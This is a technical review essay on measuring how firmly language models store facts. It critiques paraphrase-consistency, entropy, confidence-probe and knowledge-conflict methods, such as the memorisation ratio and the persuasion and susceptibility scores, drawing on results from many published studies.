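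Suppose a model gives "Ljubljana" a probability of 0.55 and "Maribor" 0.45 however the question is worded. Greedy decoding returns "Ljubljana" every time, so paraphrase consistency is perfect, but two sampled answers would match only about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51). If one rewording shifts the probabilities to 0.49 and 0.51, the greedy answer changes even though the distribution has barely changed. Paraphrase consistency with greedy answers therefore partly measures the margin between the top two answers. To separate the effect of this margin from the effect of wording, a researcher can sample several answers to each wording, then compare agreement within wordings with agreement between them.

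Semantic entropy is a sampling measure that deals with answers phrased in different ways. It groups the sampled answers by meaning and takes the entropy over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) log P(meaning)

Suppose ten samples contain "Ljubljana" four times, "The capital is Ljubljana" three times, "Ljubljana, Slovenia" twice and "Maribor" once. Their entropy is 1.28 if they are treated as four different strings, but 0.33 if they are grouped by meaning, which splits them nine to one. Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024), in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, trace the argument for this grouping to a 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues. The formula is the same as Li and colleagues' score with the sign reversed, but it is applied to repeated samples from one prompt rather than to answers from seven wordings.

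*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) also keeps the wording of the question fixed. Its score combines entropy with a "breaking temperature", roughly how far the temperature can rise before the model stops giving the correct answer. Numerical facts scored as more robust than other kinds, but a model could still answer correctly at a high temperature and fail when the question is reworded.

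### Faults in the paraphrases and in the judging

A paraphrase can change the question. For example, "native to" is looser than "born in", and a company can produce a car that someone else created. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) sensibly requires generated paraphrases to have the same truth conditions as the original and add no new sub-questions. Faghih and colleagues discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, had GPT-4.1-mini check that each asked for the same information, and used another model to check that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. When people checked about 1,250 of the resulting pairs, agreement was 92–98%, depending on the question set.

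If 5% of paraphrases change the meaning of the question, about 30% of questions with seven paraphrases will have at least one faulty one, and a single changed answer is enough to remove a question from the high group. Results from *Say It Another Way* (2025) may reflect this effect. Gemma3-12B scored 56.7% on MMLU with the original wording, 55.5% with controlled paraphrases and 54.3% with uncontrolled ones. The extra drop with uncontrolled paraphrases could come from changes in meaning or from more varied wording.

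A model may answer paraphrases of a question differently because the question has several right answers. Li and colleagues illustrate weak memory with LLaMA2-7B, which named Mark Lowry as the singer of "Mary Did You Know" for three paraphrases and Brandy Clark for another. Many singers have recorded that song, so the change of name is not necessarily a sign of weak memory. Elazar and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding relations with several possible answers from their consistency score.

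The model that groups the answers can make mistakes too, and in Li and colleagues' procedure the groups can depend on the order of the answers, because each new answer joins a group if it matches any answer already there. If the answers arrive in the order "1994", "the 1990s", "1996", a lenient model could match each to the one before and put all three in one group, although 1994 and 1996 contradict each other. If "1996" comes second, it starts its own group.

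Shared templates cause a less visible problem. PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on facts from the Wikidata database, uses one question template for each relation, and Li and colleagues paraphrased the template instead of each question. One poor paraphrase of "What is X's occupation?" would then lower the score of every occupation question. Averaging over thousands of questions would not remove the error, because they would all share it. ParaRel has the same structure, so part of the gap between 92% for capitals and 44% for owners may reflect its templates. Comparisons between facts within one relation are more trustworthy, since every fact is tested with the same wordings.

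### Confidence estimates under rewording

Rewording can shift a confidence score as well as an answer. Mahaut and colleagues tested this on eight open-weight models from the Falcon and Mistral families, all now dated, after comparing five ways of estimating confidence:

- a trained probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations
- the average log-probability of the tokens in the input
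- a confidence level that the model states in words
- P(True) for statements and, for questions, the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asks whether the model knows the answer
- agreement among ten sampled answers, for questions only

A good estimate should rank true statements above false ones, and questions the model will answer correctly above the rest. The trained probe did best on both tasks. On PopQA questions, the other methods were close to chance or below it for nearly every model. But the probe had the advantage of training on examples of the same kind. When the researchers trained it on one set of statements and tested it on another, its score fell by 0.15 to 0.31 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

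For questions, Mahaut and colleagues averaged log-probability over the tokens of the question rather than the answer. This measures how expected the question is, so the poor result on PopQA is not evidence against closed-book answer probability.

Mahaut and colleagues then generated about eight usable paraphrases of each input. The quality of the rankings hardly changed, with a standard deviation of at most three percentage points across sets of paraphrases. Confidence in individual facts was much less steady. The probe's score barely moved for many facts, but for others its standard deviation across paraphrases reached 0.5, which on a scale from 0 to 1 means that roughly half the wordings scored near 0 and half near 1. They take this as evidence that the models store some facts unstably. That may be right, but the probe is a trained classifier, so some of the instability could come from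 the probe rather than the model.

Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models, with steady averages but unsteady results on individual facts, though they measured correctness, not confidence. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) is a closer follow-up, though not a replication. It compares several estimates across 16 models, without trained probes. Its main measure is the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On SimpleQA, sampling consistency reached 0.79, paraphrase consistency 0.77 and stated confidence 0.49. Sampling consistency was slightly ahead of paraphrase consistency on all six benchmarks, so the extra work of paraphrasing did not improve predictions of correctness. This doesn't settle which of the two better reflects how strongly a model stores a fact, since a model can be consistently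 wrong.

Wu and colleagues' own method adds a neutral sentence on the same topic before the question, without rewording the question itself. For example, they put a remark that artists can release an EP in any year before a question about which EP Rosalía released in 2019. They sample 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, then measure how much the two sets differ. The method reached 0.82 on SimpleQA, and it avoids the risk that a paraphrase changes the question's meaning.

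Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, looked for the same instability inside 16 open-weight models. They changed the wording, format, context and language of prompts and recorded each model's internal state just before it began to answer. After removing the shift common to all facts, they measured how far each fact's state had moved and divided this by the typical distance between two facts of the same type. Their stability score is 1/(1 + d), where d is that ratio, so 0.5 means that the state moved as far as the typical distance between two such facts. On factual questions, nine of the 16 models averaged below 0.5.

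Stability still predicted accuracy within a model. Shi and colleagues took items that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in the original form, measured their stability under some kinds of change and tested accuracy under another. The more stable items stayed correct 83.8% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the less stable ones. The relationship was less clear between models. OLMo-2-32B was more accurate on facts than OLMo-2-13B (90.3% against 86.5%) but had a lower stability score (0.44 against 0.56).

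## Resistance to a passage that contradicts the model

Unlike a paraphrase, a conflict test gives the model text that supports a different answer. The experimenter first asks a question closed-book, such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?", and records the answer, say "Ljubljana". The experimenter then finds or writes a passage that supports another answer, such as a paragraph describing Maribor as the capital, and asks again with the passage in the prompt. The model may keep its closed-book answer, adopt the passage's answer or give some other answer.

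Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summarised such results with the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = kept / (kept + adopted)

Suppose one model keeps 20 of its 100 answers, adopts the passage's answer 50 times and gives something else 30 times. Its ratio is 20/70, or 29%. Suppose a second model keeps 2, adopts 5 and gives something else 93 times. Its ratio is also 29%, although the passages changed 98 of its answers. The formula ignores the "something else" replies, so the ratio is hard to interpret without knowing their share.

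The ratio is also calculated over a set of questions. One question with one passage shows only whether the model kept its own answer or adopted the passage's, so measuring how strongly the model stores a single fact takes many passages or access to the model's probabilities.

### Swapping one name in a passage

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a model that is small by present standards, to answer questions from retrieved passages. They took questions whose answers are people, dates, numbers, organisations or places, each paired with a passage containing the answer. In each passage, they replaced every mention of the answer with a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany".

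Their baseline was T5's answer with the unaltered passage, not its closed-book answer. They kept the questions that T5 answered correctly this way, so it may have read some of those answers from the passage without having stored them. A low ratio can therefore mean that T5 had no stored answer that conflicted with the altered passage.

After fine-tuning on Natural Questions, T5's ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data, but only 1.5% on new questions with unseen answers. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) applied the same split with more realistic replacement answers and also found a lower ratio for unseen answers. Much of what the ratio measured seems to have come from fine-tuning, which makes the ratio harder to relate to pretraining data.

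The ratio also depends on how much a model has learned to rely on passages. T5 kept more of its original answers when the passages in its fine-tuning data were less relevant, and very few when every passage contained the answer. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the fine-tuning data, enlarging it by about a quarter, the ratio fell from 27.1% to 1.9%. Accuracy on the unaltered versions of the same questions rose slightly, from 62.7% to 64.2%. T5 is much more likely to have learned to rely on its passages than to have lost the facts.

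Model size also had a large effect. On questions with familiar answers, the ratio rose from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Larger models probably store more, but the fine-tuning result suggests that storage may not explain the whole increase.

### Passages written from scratch

A swapped name can leave clues to the original answer. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the capital of the United States, the sentence still mentions the Washington Monument. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether these clues explain why models ignore altered passages. For eight now-dated models, including GPT-4, they recorded each model's closed-book answer and a short background passage the model wrote to support it. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. In one such passage,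 Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France, houses the royal palace and is listed as the capital on the French government's website.

Before running the test, the researchers used a separate model to filter out questions whose passage didn't support its answer. They also dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background passage, which happened on 2.3% to 16.6% of PopQA questions, depending on the model. To make replies easy to score, they offered three options: the closed-book answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

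The models, especially the three commercial ones, often kept their closed-book answers when the passage had swapped names, but they mostly adopted the new answer when given a single fluent passage. The same models read both kinds of passage, so the difference must come from the passages. When Xie and colleagues supplied two fluent passages for the new answer, the memorisation ratio on PopQA ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%, with GPT-4 at 8.9%. The models gave up most of their answers even though the filters should have left mainly well-settled ones.

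Xie and colleagues attribute this to coherence, which is probably part of the explanation. But a passage written from scratch also gives more evidence for the claim, such as the royal palace and the government website, while swapping a name adds none.

### Real documents

When a passage contradicts the model in ordinary use, the passage is usually right. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues reproduced this situation in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), using six question-answering datasets. They collected closed-book answers, kept the wrong ones that the real document contradicted, and asked those questions again with the document. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B repeated their wrong answers in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases.

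| Study | Answer recorded first | Contradicting passage | How often the models kept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | Correct answer given with the original passage | Original passage with the answer swapped | Ratio of 27.1% if the answer occurred in fine-tuning, 1.5% if not |
| Xie and colleagues | Closed-book answer, right or wrong | Two fluent generated passages | Ratio of 1.7–15.8% |
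| Kortukov and colleagues | Wrong closed-book answer | Real document with the correct answer | 0.1–6.2% of replies |

The low rates in the last row are weak evidence about well-stored facts, because a wrong closed-book answer is often a guess. Kortukov and colleagues also chose the prompt that gave the highest accuracy with documents, which favours models that follow the document. Averaged over the datasets, Llama2-7B gave the document's answer in 77.0% of cases, kept its old answer in 1.6% and gave a different wrong answer in 21.3%, so most of its errors were new ones. The memorisation ratio for those averages is 2%, which doesn't reflect these new errors.

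### Other text in the prompt

On most of the datasets, the document mentioned most of the answers that Llama2-7B kept. For example, the model answered "Beyoncé" closed-book when asked who headlined a Super Bowl halftime show, and the document names Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. Across the datasets, Llama2-7B kept its answer 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points more often when the document contained it.

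Kortukov and colleagues then inserted the closed-book answer after the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On the SQuAD dataset, this raised the share of kept answers from 0.4% to 12.0%. Part of that increase may not come from memory, since a model that copies words from its prompt might also copy another wrong name inserted in the same place.

Full supporting passages have a much larger effect. When Xie and colleagues showed each model its own background passage alongside a contradicting one, the memorisation ratio on PopQA rose to between 43.0% and 65.4%, an effect they call confirmation bias. GPT-4's ratio reached about 80% for questions about the most popular subjects, which is at least consistent with popular facts being stored more strongly. But the order of the passages also mattered. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when its own passage came first and 82.8% when the contradicting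 passage came first. Only the order had changed, so a ratio from a two-passage test means little unless the order is random or balanced.

Even irrelevant text can change a model's closed-book answer. When Xie and colleagues gave the models only an irrelevant retrieved passage, ChatGPT kept its closed-book answer on 9.8% of the questions, chose "uncertain" on 72.0% and picked an irrelevant answer on 18.2%. Llama2-7B kept its answer on 6.3% and picked an irrelevant one on 92.4%. These passages didn't contradict the models, so the changes can't be failures to resist contradiction. ChatGPT's "uncertain" answers may not be failures at all, because the researchers wanted models to abstain when no passage supported an answer. A conflict test therefore needs a control with an irrelevant passage. Without one, the experimenter will attribute to the contradiction changes that any passage would have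 caused.

### Measuring how far the probabilities move

Counting kept answers also misses changes that stop short of a reversal. If the probability of "Ljubljana" falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the model keeps its answer and the count records no effect. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores based on the whole distribution over answers. The persuasion score measures the effect of one passage c on one question q:

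ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × ln [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

For every possible answer a, the formula compares the probability after the passage with a baseline probability, takes the logarithm of the ratio and weights it by the probability after the passage. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Its unit here is the nat, which simply means that the logarithms are natural ones. The score is 0 if the passage changes nothing. The susceptibility score averages it over passages:

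χ(q) = Σ꜀ p(c) × ψ(c, q)

A low susceptibility score is supposed to indicate that the model relies on what it learned in training. Whether it does depends on the baseline. Suppose for now that the baseline is the closed-book distribution, that there are only two possible answers and that a passage raises the new answer to 0.99. If the new answer began at 0.01, the persuasion score is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5 nats

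If it began at 0.5, the score is

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats

The model ends in the same state both times, but the score is seven times higher for the more strongly stored fact. A passage that only raises the new answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 scores 0.04. Strongly stored facts therefore tend to have higher scores than weakly stored ones when a passage overturns them, but low scores when they withstand it. The score alone doesn't show which case applies, so researchers who rank facts by it should also report the closed-book probability and the final answer.

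### What the susceptibility score averages over

The paper measures susceptibility against a baseline, p(a | q), that averages the model's answer distributions over all the passages. The appendix gives every sampled passage equal weight. The formula doesn't use the model's answers to the bare question, although the paper describes susceptibility as how far the model can be moved from its original answers, which suggests a closed-book baseline.

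The susceptibility score therefore does not measure an effect shared by all the passages. If every passage moved the model from "Ljubljana" to "Maribor" by the same amount, each resulting distribution would equal the average, and the score would be 0. The score measures how much the answer varies from passage to passage, so it depends heavily on which passages are used.

Du and colleagues took 122 relations from YAGO, a database of facts about people, places and works. For each relation, they chose 50 real entities, had GPT-4 invent 50 more, and built 600 one-sentence passages, six for each entity: two plain statements ("The capital of X is Y"), two assertive ones with a word such as "definitely", and two negations. For a question about one entity, such as Slovenia, 594 of the 600 passages are therefore about other entities.

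Suppose a model gives the wrong answer, "Maribor", a probability of 0.01 after each of the 594 irrelevant sentences and 0.99 after each of the six about Slovenia. The relevant sentences overturn the fact every time, yet the susceptibility score is only about 0.04 nats because they make up 1% of the sample. Now suppose another fact is stored so weakly that irrelevant sentences can change the answer, and the wrong answer has a probability of 0.1 after half of the 600 sentences and 0.9 after the other half. The score for that fact is about 0.37 nats. Computed this way, susceptibility mostly reflects how steady an answer is when unrelated sentences come before the question, which may well be related to storage but isn't resistance to contradiction.

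### Checks on the two scores

Du and colleagues tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which were trained on a public corpus, the Pile. They used next-token probabilities instead of the probabilities of whole answers, so their method can't distinguish between answers that begin with the same token. For each relation, they used two open questions (such as "What is the capital of X?") and two yes–no questions.

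A valid persuasion score should be higher for sentences that get the model to give the answer they state than for sentences that leave the model's answer unchanged. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, it was significantly higher for 59% of relations with open questions and 34% with yes–no questions. Sentences that named the entity in the question scored higher than the rest for 95–100% of relations with open questions, depending on the model. This second result is reassuring, but it is a minimal test that any credible score should pass.

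For susceptibility, the researchers computed a separate memorisation ratio for each entity. The highest susceptibility scores fell as the ratio rose, but many entities had low values of both. For yes–no questions, typical susceptibility rose with the ratio. The paper counts the falling upper limit as evidence of validity. This evidence is modest because both measures use the same model's responses to the same sentences. If those sentences hardly ever change the answer, they usually can't be moving the distribution much.

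Comparing real with invented entities is a better check, because the model can't have stored facts about entities that GPT-4 made up. Real entities had significantly lower susceptibility in 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and in 61 with yes–no questions. The smallest model showed no significant difference in any relation. The score therefore partly reflects familiarity, but not reliably enough to rank individual facts.

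The paper reports the same Spearman rank correlation, −0.23 on a scale from −1 to 1, for two analyses of the training data. In the first, the researchers searched about a third of the Pile and counted how often each entity occurred within 50 words of its answer. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, entities with higher counts tended to have lower susceptibility, averaged over the questions about them. The second analysis, which covers only open questions, relates how often a relation's real entities occur in the Pile to how clearly their scores differ from those of the invented ones. The same test found nothing significant for yes–no questions.

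Only the analysis of co-occurrence counts concerns individual facts, and its correlation of −0.23 is weak. As with the memorisation ratio, the main pattern is that rare facts can have any score but frequent ones rarely have high scores. Given the sample of sentences, this suggests that frequent facts are less sensitive to stray text, but it doesn't show that they are harder to contradict.

### When the model has already answered

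The lone-passage test has a more basic problem with recent models, which nearly always follow the passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, tests five models on 450 PopQA questions, divided into three groups of 150 by their subjects' Wikipedia page views. Each contradicting passage is one confident sentence, such as one that names David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed.

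In the simplest condition, this sentence comes directly before the question. In another, the conversation already contains the question and the model's own closed-book answer. The next message says that a new source disagrees, gives the sentence and repeats the question. The table shows how often each model gave the sentence's answer.

| Model | Sentence alone, least popular | Sentence alone, most popular | After answering, least popular | After answering, most popular |
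|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

Claude followed the lone sentence on 99.1% of the 450 questions, which leaves about four exceptions, too few to determine which facts are resistant to contradiction. The facts may differ a good deal in strength, but this ceiling effect would hide the differences. When Claude had already answered, the rate fell to 85.1%, and most of the resistance was on popular subjects. Only Llama showed a clear effect of popularity with the sentence alone.

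For each model in the condition with an earlier answer, Jeripity Venkata fitted a regression that used the logarithm of page views to predict whether the model followed the sentence. All five coefficients are statistically significant and range from −0.38 to −0.50. Claude's coefficient of −0.39 means that ten times as many page views cut the odds of following the sentence by about 59%, assuming natural logarithms. Gemini's coefficient is the largest but by far the least certain. Its rates barely differ between the groups, and the effect loses significance when replies that give neither answer are counted separately. Jeripity Venkata calls the Gemini effect suggestive, so I consider the result doubtful for Gemini and solid for the other four models.

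The earlier answer has to be in the conversation as the model's own reply. When the prompt instead told the model "You said" followed by its answer, GPT-5.5 followed the contradicting sentence 98.2% of the time, against 84.0% in the two-turn version. Storage can't explain that difference, because the weights and the facts were the same. It may come from a tendency to stay consistent with earlier turns, or from the announcement that a new source disagrees, which appears only in the two-turn version. But both influences apply equally to popular and obscure subjects, so they don't by themselves explain why the model resists more on popular ones.

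Scoring also has to separate cases where the model keeps its own answer from cases where it gives neither answer. DeepSeek followed the contradicting sentence in 53.4% of the two-turn cases, gave neither answer in 25.5%, and kept its own answer in about 21%. Its memorisation ratio, which excludes the cases with neither answer, is therefore roughly 28%.

Popularity is also confounded with correctness. The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a passage, so many of the answers they kept or gave up were wrong. In the "You said" condition, Llama followed the sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference. For Llama at least, the difference supports the suspicion that the wrong answers in Kortukov and colleagues' study were unusually easy to displace. It also means that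 a model may resist contradiction more on popular facts because it is more often right about them. The regressions include only page views, so they can't separate popularity from correctness, as the preprint acknowledges.

The preprint treats page views as a measure of exposure, but they record how many people read an article, and nobody outside the companies can count how often a fact appears in most of these models' training data. Jeripity Venkata also tested how often editors had revised each subject's Wikidata entry, but the number of revisions predicted nothing once the regression included page views. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Augenstein's group that changeable facts behave differently, because PopQA consists mostly of facts that don't change, such as who directed a film.

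### What the instructions ask for

Neither kind of prompt specifies which source the user wants the model to use. Jeripity Venkata specified the source on 100 of the questions. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed the false sentence almost every time. When the prompt instead warned that the document might contain errors and asked the models to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 50.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%. Gemini had followed it almost regardless of popularity in the earlier conditions, so its low resistance there was evidently due to deferring to the prompt rather than lacking stored facts.

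With the instruction to use stored knowledge, the three commercial models are no longer at the ceiling, but they now follow the sentence too rarely to grade facts. Each followed it on four of the 34 questions about the least popular subjects and on at most one of the 33 about the most popular. Llama and DeepSeek followed it more often. Llama's rate fell from 55.9% for the least popular subjects to 27.3% for the most popular, and DeepSeek's from 76.5% to 39.4%.

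Instructions don't always work this well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models full passages and told them to answer from their own knowledge. They used only questions for which a model gave the same answer across several prompt wordings and rejected the alternative. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with it and 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted it. With the opposite instruction, to rely only on the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim than when it agreed with the model.

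These results seem to conflict with the single-digit rates for GPT-5.5 and Claude, but the tests differ in more than the model. Sun and colleagues used passages from datasets of real disagreements, where each question has at least two acceptable answers, so a model that changes its answer after reading a good case for the other side doesn't necessarily store the fact weakly. Their passages also offered much more support than one bare sentence. They also varied the strength of the instruction, which changed the scores but not the order of the passage types.

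### Implausible answers

The same experiment included passages rewritten to be implausible. For example, if a model says a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an implausible one to a dance party. GPT-5.2's accuracy from its own knowledge was 71.8% with implausible passages and 33.7% with plausible ones, so an implausible passage can make a weakly stored fact look well stored. Longpre and colleagues had found a similar effect in T5. When they replaced a date or number with a name or place, T5 kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

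Implausibility becomes a confound when it varies with popularity. Jeripity Venkata drew each false answer at random from other answers to the same kind of question, and some were impossible. One sentence named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE, as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another named a director for *Breaking Bad* who had died decades before the show began in 2008. A model that has stored when Rand Paul lives can reject the king even if it hasn't firmly stored who Paul's father is. Models are likely to store more such background about famous people than about obscure ones, so a model could resist contradictions of popular facts better even if it stored those facts no more strongly.

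These cases were found among 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the lone sentence. Llama had answered most of the 60 correctly closed-book, and a minority involved impossible answers. Leaving out all 60 reduced the effect of popularity in the two-turn condition from 0.34 to 0.16 on Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, but the effect remained significant. This correction is harsh because it also discards many of the facts that Llama probably stores best. A cleaner test would use false answers that are equally believable for famous and obscure subjects, such as a director who was working in the same genre when the film came out.

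## Whether the three measures agree with one another

If closed-book probability, paraphrase consistency and resistance to contradiction all reflect how strongly a model stores a fact, a fact that scores high on one should usually score high on the others. Probability and paraphrase consistency overlap because both depend partly on how much more probable the answer is than the next most likely one, so resistance is a more independent check.

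### Probability and resistance

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, compiled 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a document that contains the answer. They altered the answer in the document by different amounts, for example by multiplying a number by between 0.1 and 10. They then asked six models, all now dated, the questions with and without the document. GPT-4o adopted the document's answer in 60.8% of the cases where its closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong, and Claude Opus did so in 31.3%.

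For the three models that supplied token probabilities, the researchers calculated the length-normalised probability of each closed-book answer, sorted the answers into ten bins and fitted a line to the share of replies in each bin that followed the document. Replies followed the document more often when the closed-book answer was less probable, with slopes ranging from −0.1 to −0.45. A slope of −0.45 means that replies follow the document 4.5 percentage points less often when the closed-book answer has a probability of 0.8 than when it has a probability of 0.7. With a slope of −0.1, the difference is one percentage point.

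Probability predicted resistance better for dates than for news. One likely reason is that the news articles were from March 2024, probably too late to be in the models' training data. GPT-4o answered only 8.8% of the news questions correctly without the document, yet it gave its answers an average probability of 0.47. Most of those answers must have been guesses, so there is little reason to expect their probabilities to predict resistance well.

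The relationship also doesn't hold in comparisons between models. The last column below shows the memorisation ratio, calculated from the reported shares, for cases where the closed-book answer was right and the document was wrong.

| Model | Mean closed-book probability | Closed-book accuracy | Memorisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 46.7% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.57 | 34.4% | 27% |
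| Llama-3 8B | 0.73 | 22.8% | 28% |

Llama-3 gave its answers the highest average probability, but it was the least accurate of the three models and kept its correct answers less often than GPT-4o did.

The prompt's instructions also affect the slope. When a prompt invited GPT-4 to use its own judgement instead of demanding strict adherence to the document, the model followed the document less often and the slope was steeper. An experimenter may therefore find no link between probability and resistance simply because the prompt was strict.

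### Consistency and resistance

Li and colleagues scored each question by how well a model's answers to seven paraphrases agreed, then tested whether that score predicted resistance to contradiction. They replaced the name or number in the model's closed-book answer to make a false claim, which they turned into a one-sentence passage. They discarded false answers that the model had already given to one of the paraphrases. The model then chose between its closed-book answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

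In all six models and on both datasets, the share of kept answers rose with paraphrase consistency. Some of this trend may not come from the contradiction. A model that answers "1994" to only four of seven wordings of a question might not choose "1994" every time even without a contradicting passage. A control with the same three options and no passage would show how much of the trend comes from the contradiction. Still, a trend that appears in every model is reasonable evidence that the two measures measure something in common.

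The shares for whole models look very different. These are the results on Natural Questions with one sentence of evidence:

| Model | Kept its answer | Adopted the passage's answer | Chose "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 50.0% | 48.0% | 2.0% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 26.4% | 59.9% | 13.7% |
| ChatGPT | 19.5% | 75.2% | 5.4% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0.0% |
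| Claude 3.5 | 2.0% | 56.4% | 41.6% |

LLaMA3.2-3B had the lowest average consistency but kept the second-highest share of its answers when contradicted. Claude 3.5 had high consistency but kept the lowest share. Consistency therefore predicts which answers a given model will keep, but not which model will keep the most.

The likely explanation is that a reply to a contradiction depends both on the stored fact and on how training has shaped the model's handling of contradictions in general. That general tendency is the same for every question put to one model, so differences in storage can be detected within a model, but it varies enough between models to obscure them. Claude tended to choose "uncertain", especially on questions it had answered consistently. If every reply that rejects the passage's answer counts as resistance, Claude resisted 43.6% of the time and moves from last place to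 second, behind GPT-4 at 52.0%. LLaMA3.2-3B, at 40.1%, remains an exception even under this count.

The ranking of the two models also depends on the passage. When Li and colleagues repeated the same sentence three times, the share of answers GPT-4 kept fell from 50.0% to 17.3%, while ChatGPT's share rose from 19.5% to 22.1%. This reversed the ranking, although the repetition added no evidence and did not change either model's weights.

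On PopQA, whose subjects are generally less well known, every model kept a smaller share of its answers, with GPT-4 keeping 13.3% and LLaMA2-7B 0.4%. This fits the idea that models store obscure facts less strongly, although the researchers obtained the false answers for the two datasets in different ways.

### When uncertainty fails to predict persuasion

The main contrary evidence comes from the experiments that Augenstein summarised. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested three models with 7 billion parameters on static, changeable and disputed facts. They paired each question about a static or changeable fact with two versions of a Wikipedia passage, the original and one with the answer replaced by a similar one. To measure a model's uncertainty, they sampled ten answers and calculated their semantic entropy. To measure the passage's effect, they adapted the persuasion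 score to compare groups of sampled answers with the same meaning.

For Llama-2 on changeable facts, the persuasion score was almost uncorrelated with closed-book semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty (0.003), and only weakly correlated with the subject's page views (0.10). The best of the three predictors was the number of times editors had changed the fact on Wikidata, but that correlation was also weak (−0.27).

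A regression then predicted whether the model would adopt the passage's answer or repeat its own. The predictors were the number of edits, the page views of the subject and of the answer, and the semantic entropy with and without the passage. Together they explained 13.9% of the variance for Llama-2, 11.6% for Mistral and 19.7% for Qwen2. The paper calls this a logistic regression, but the intercepts match the overall share of cases where the model adopted the passage's answer (87% for Llama-2), so the coefficients appear to be changes in probability. If so, Llama-2's chance of adopting the passage's answer fell by 8 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the number of edits, by 5 points for the answer's page views and by 3 for the subject's. The effect of semantic entropy without the passage was close to zero for Llama-2, slightly negative for Mistral and slightly positive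 for Qwen2.

Popularity correlates positively with the persuasion score but has a negative coefficient in the regression. These results are compatible because a passage scores higher when it overturns a strongly stored fact, so popular facts can be harder to overturn and still have higher average scores.

These results don't directly contradict those of Li and colleagues, who varied the wording of the question instead of resampling one prompt. The version of semantic entropy that Marjanović and colleagues used also has a serious flaw as a measure of uncertainty. For V groups of answers, their formula is

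entropy ≈ −(1/V) × Σ log P(meaning)

This formula counts every group equally, however improbable. Suppose a model gives two meanings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The usual formula, which weights each group by its probability, gives an uncertainty of 0.33, but this one gives 1.20. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, both formulas give 0.69. The equal-weight formula therefore rates the more settled model as more uncertain, so it is a poor way to test whether uncertainty predicts persuasion.

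The models' closed-book accuracy was also low, between 7% and 13% on the static and changeable questions, so most of the answers that the passages challenged were wrong. The study therefore can't show much about how resistance varies among well-stored facts.

Even the result on changeability only partly reflects resistance. Llama-2 switched to the passage's answer in 78.4% of cases for static facts and 61.0% for changeable ones, a fall of 17 points. It repeated its own answer in 6.2% of cases for static facts and 9.4% for changeable ones, a rise of only 3 points. Most of the difference came from other outcomes, such as a new wrong answer. Answers may be harder to find in passages about frequently edited facts, for instance because these passages mention several jobs a person has held.

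### Popularity against changeability

Jeripity Venkata found the opposite pattern in 2026: page views predicted resistance, but edit counts did not. He suggests that the results differ because the two studies used different kinds of fact. In his account, an edit to a political office's entry may record a real change, while an edit to a film's entry is usually routine upkeep.

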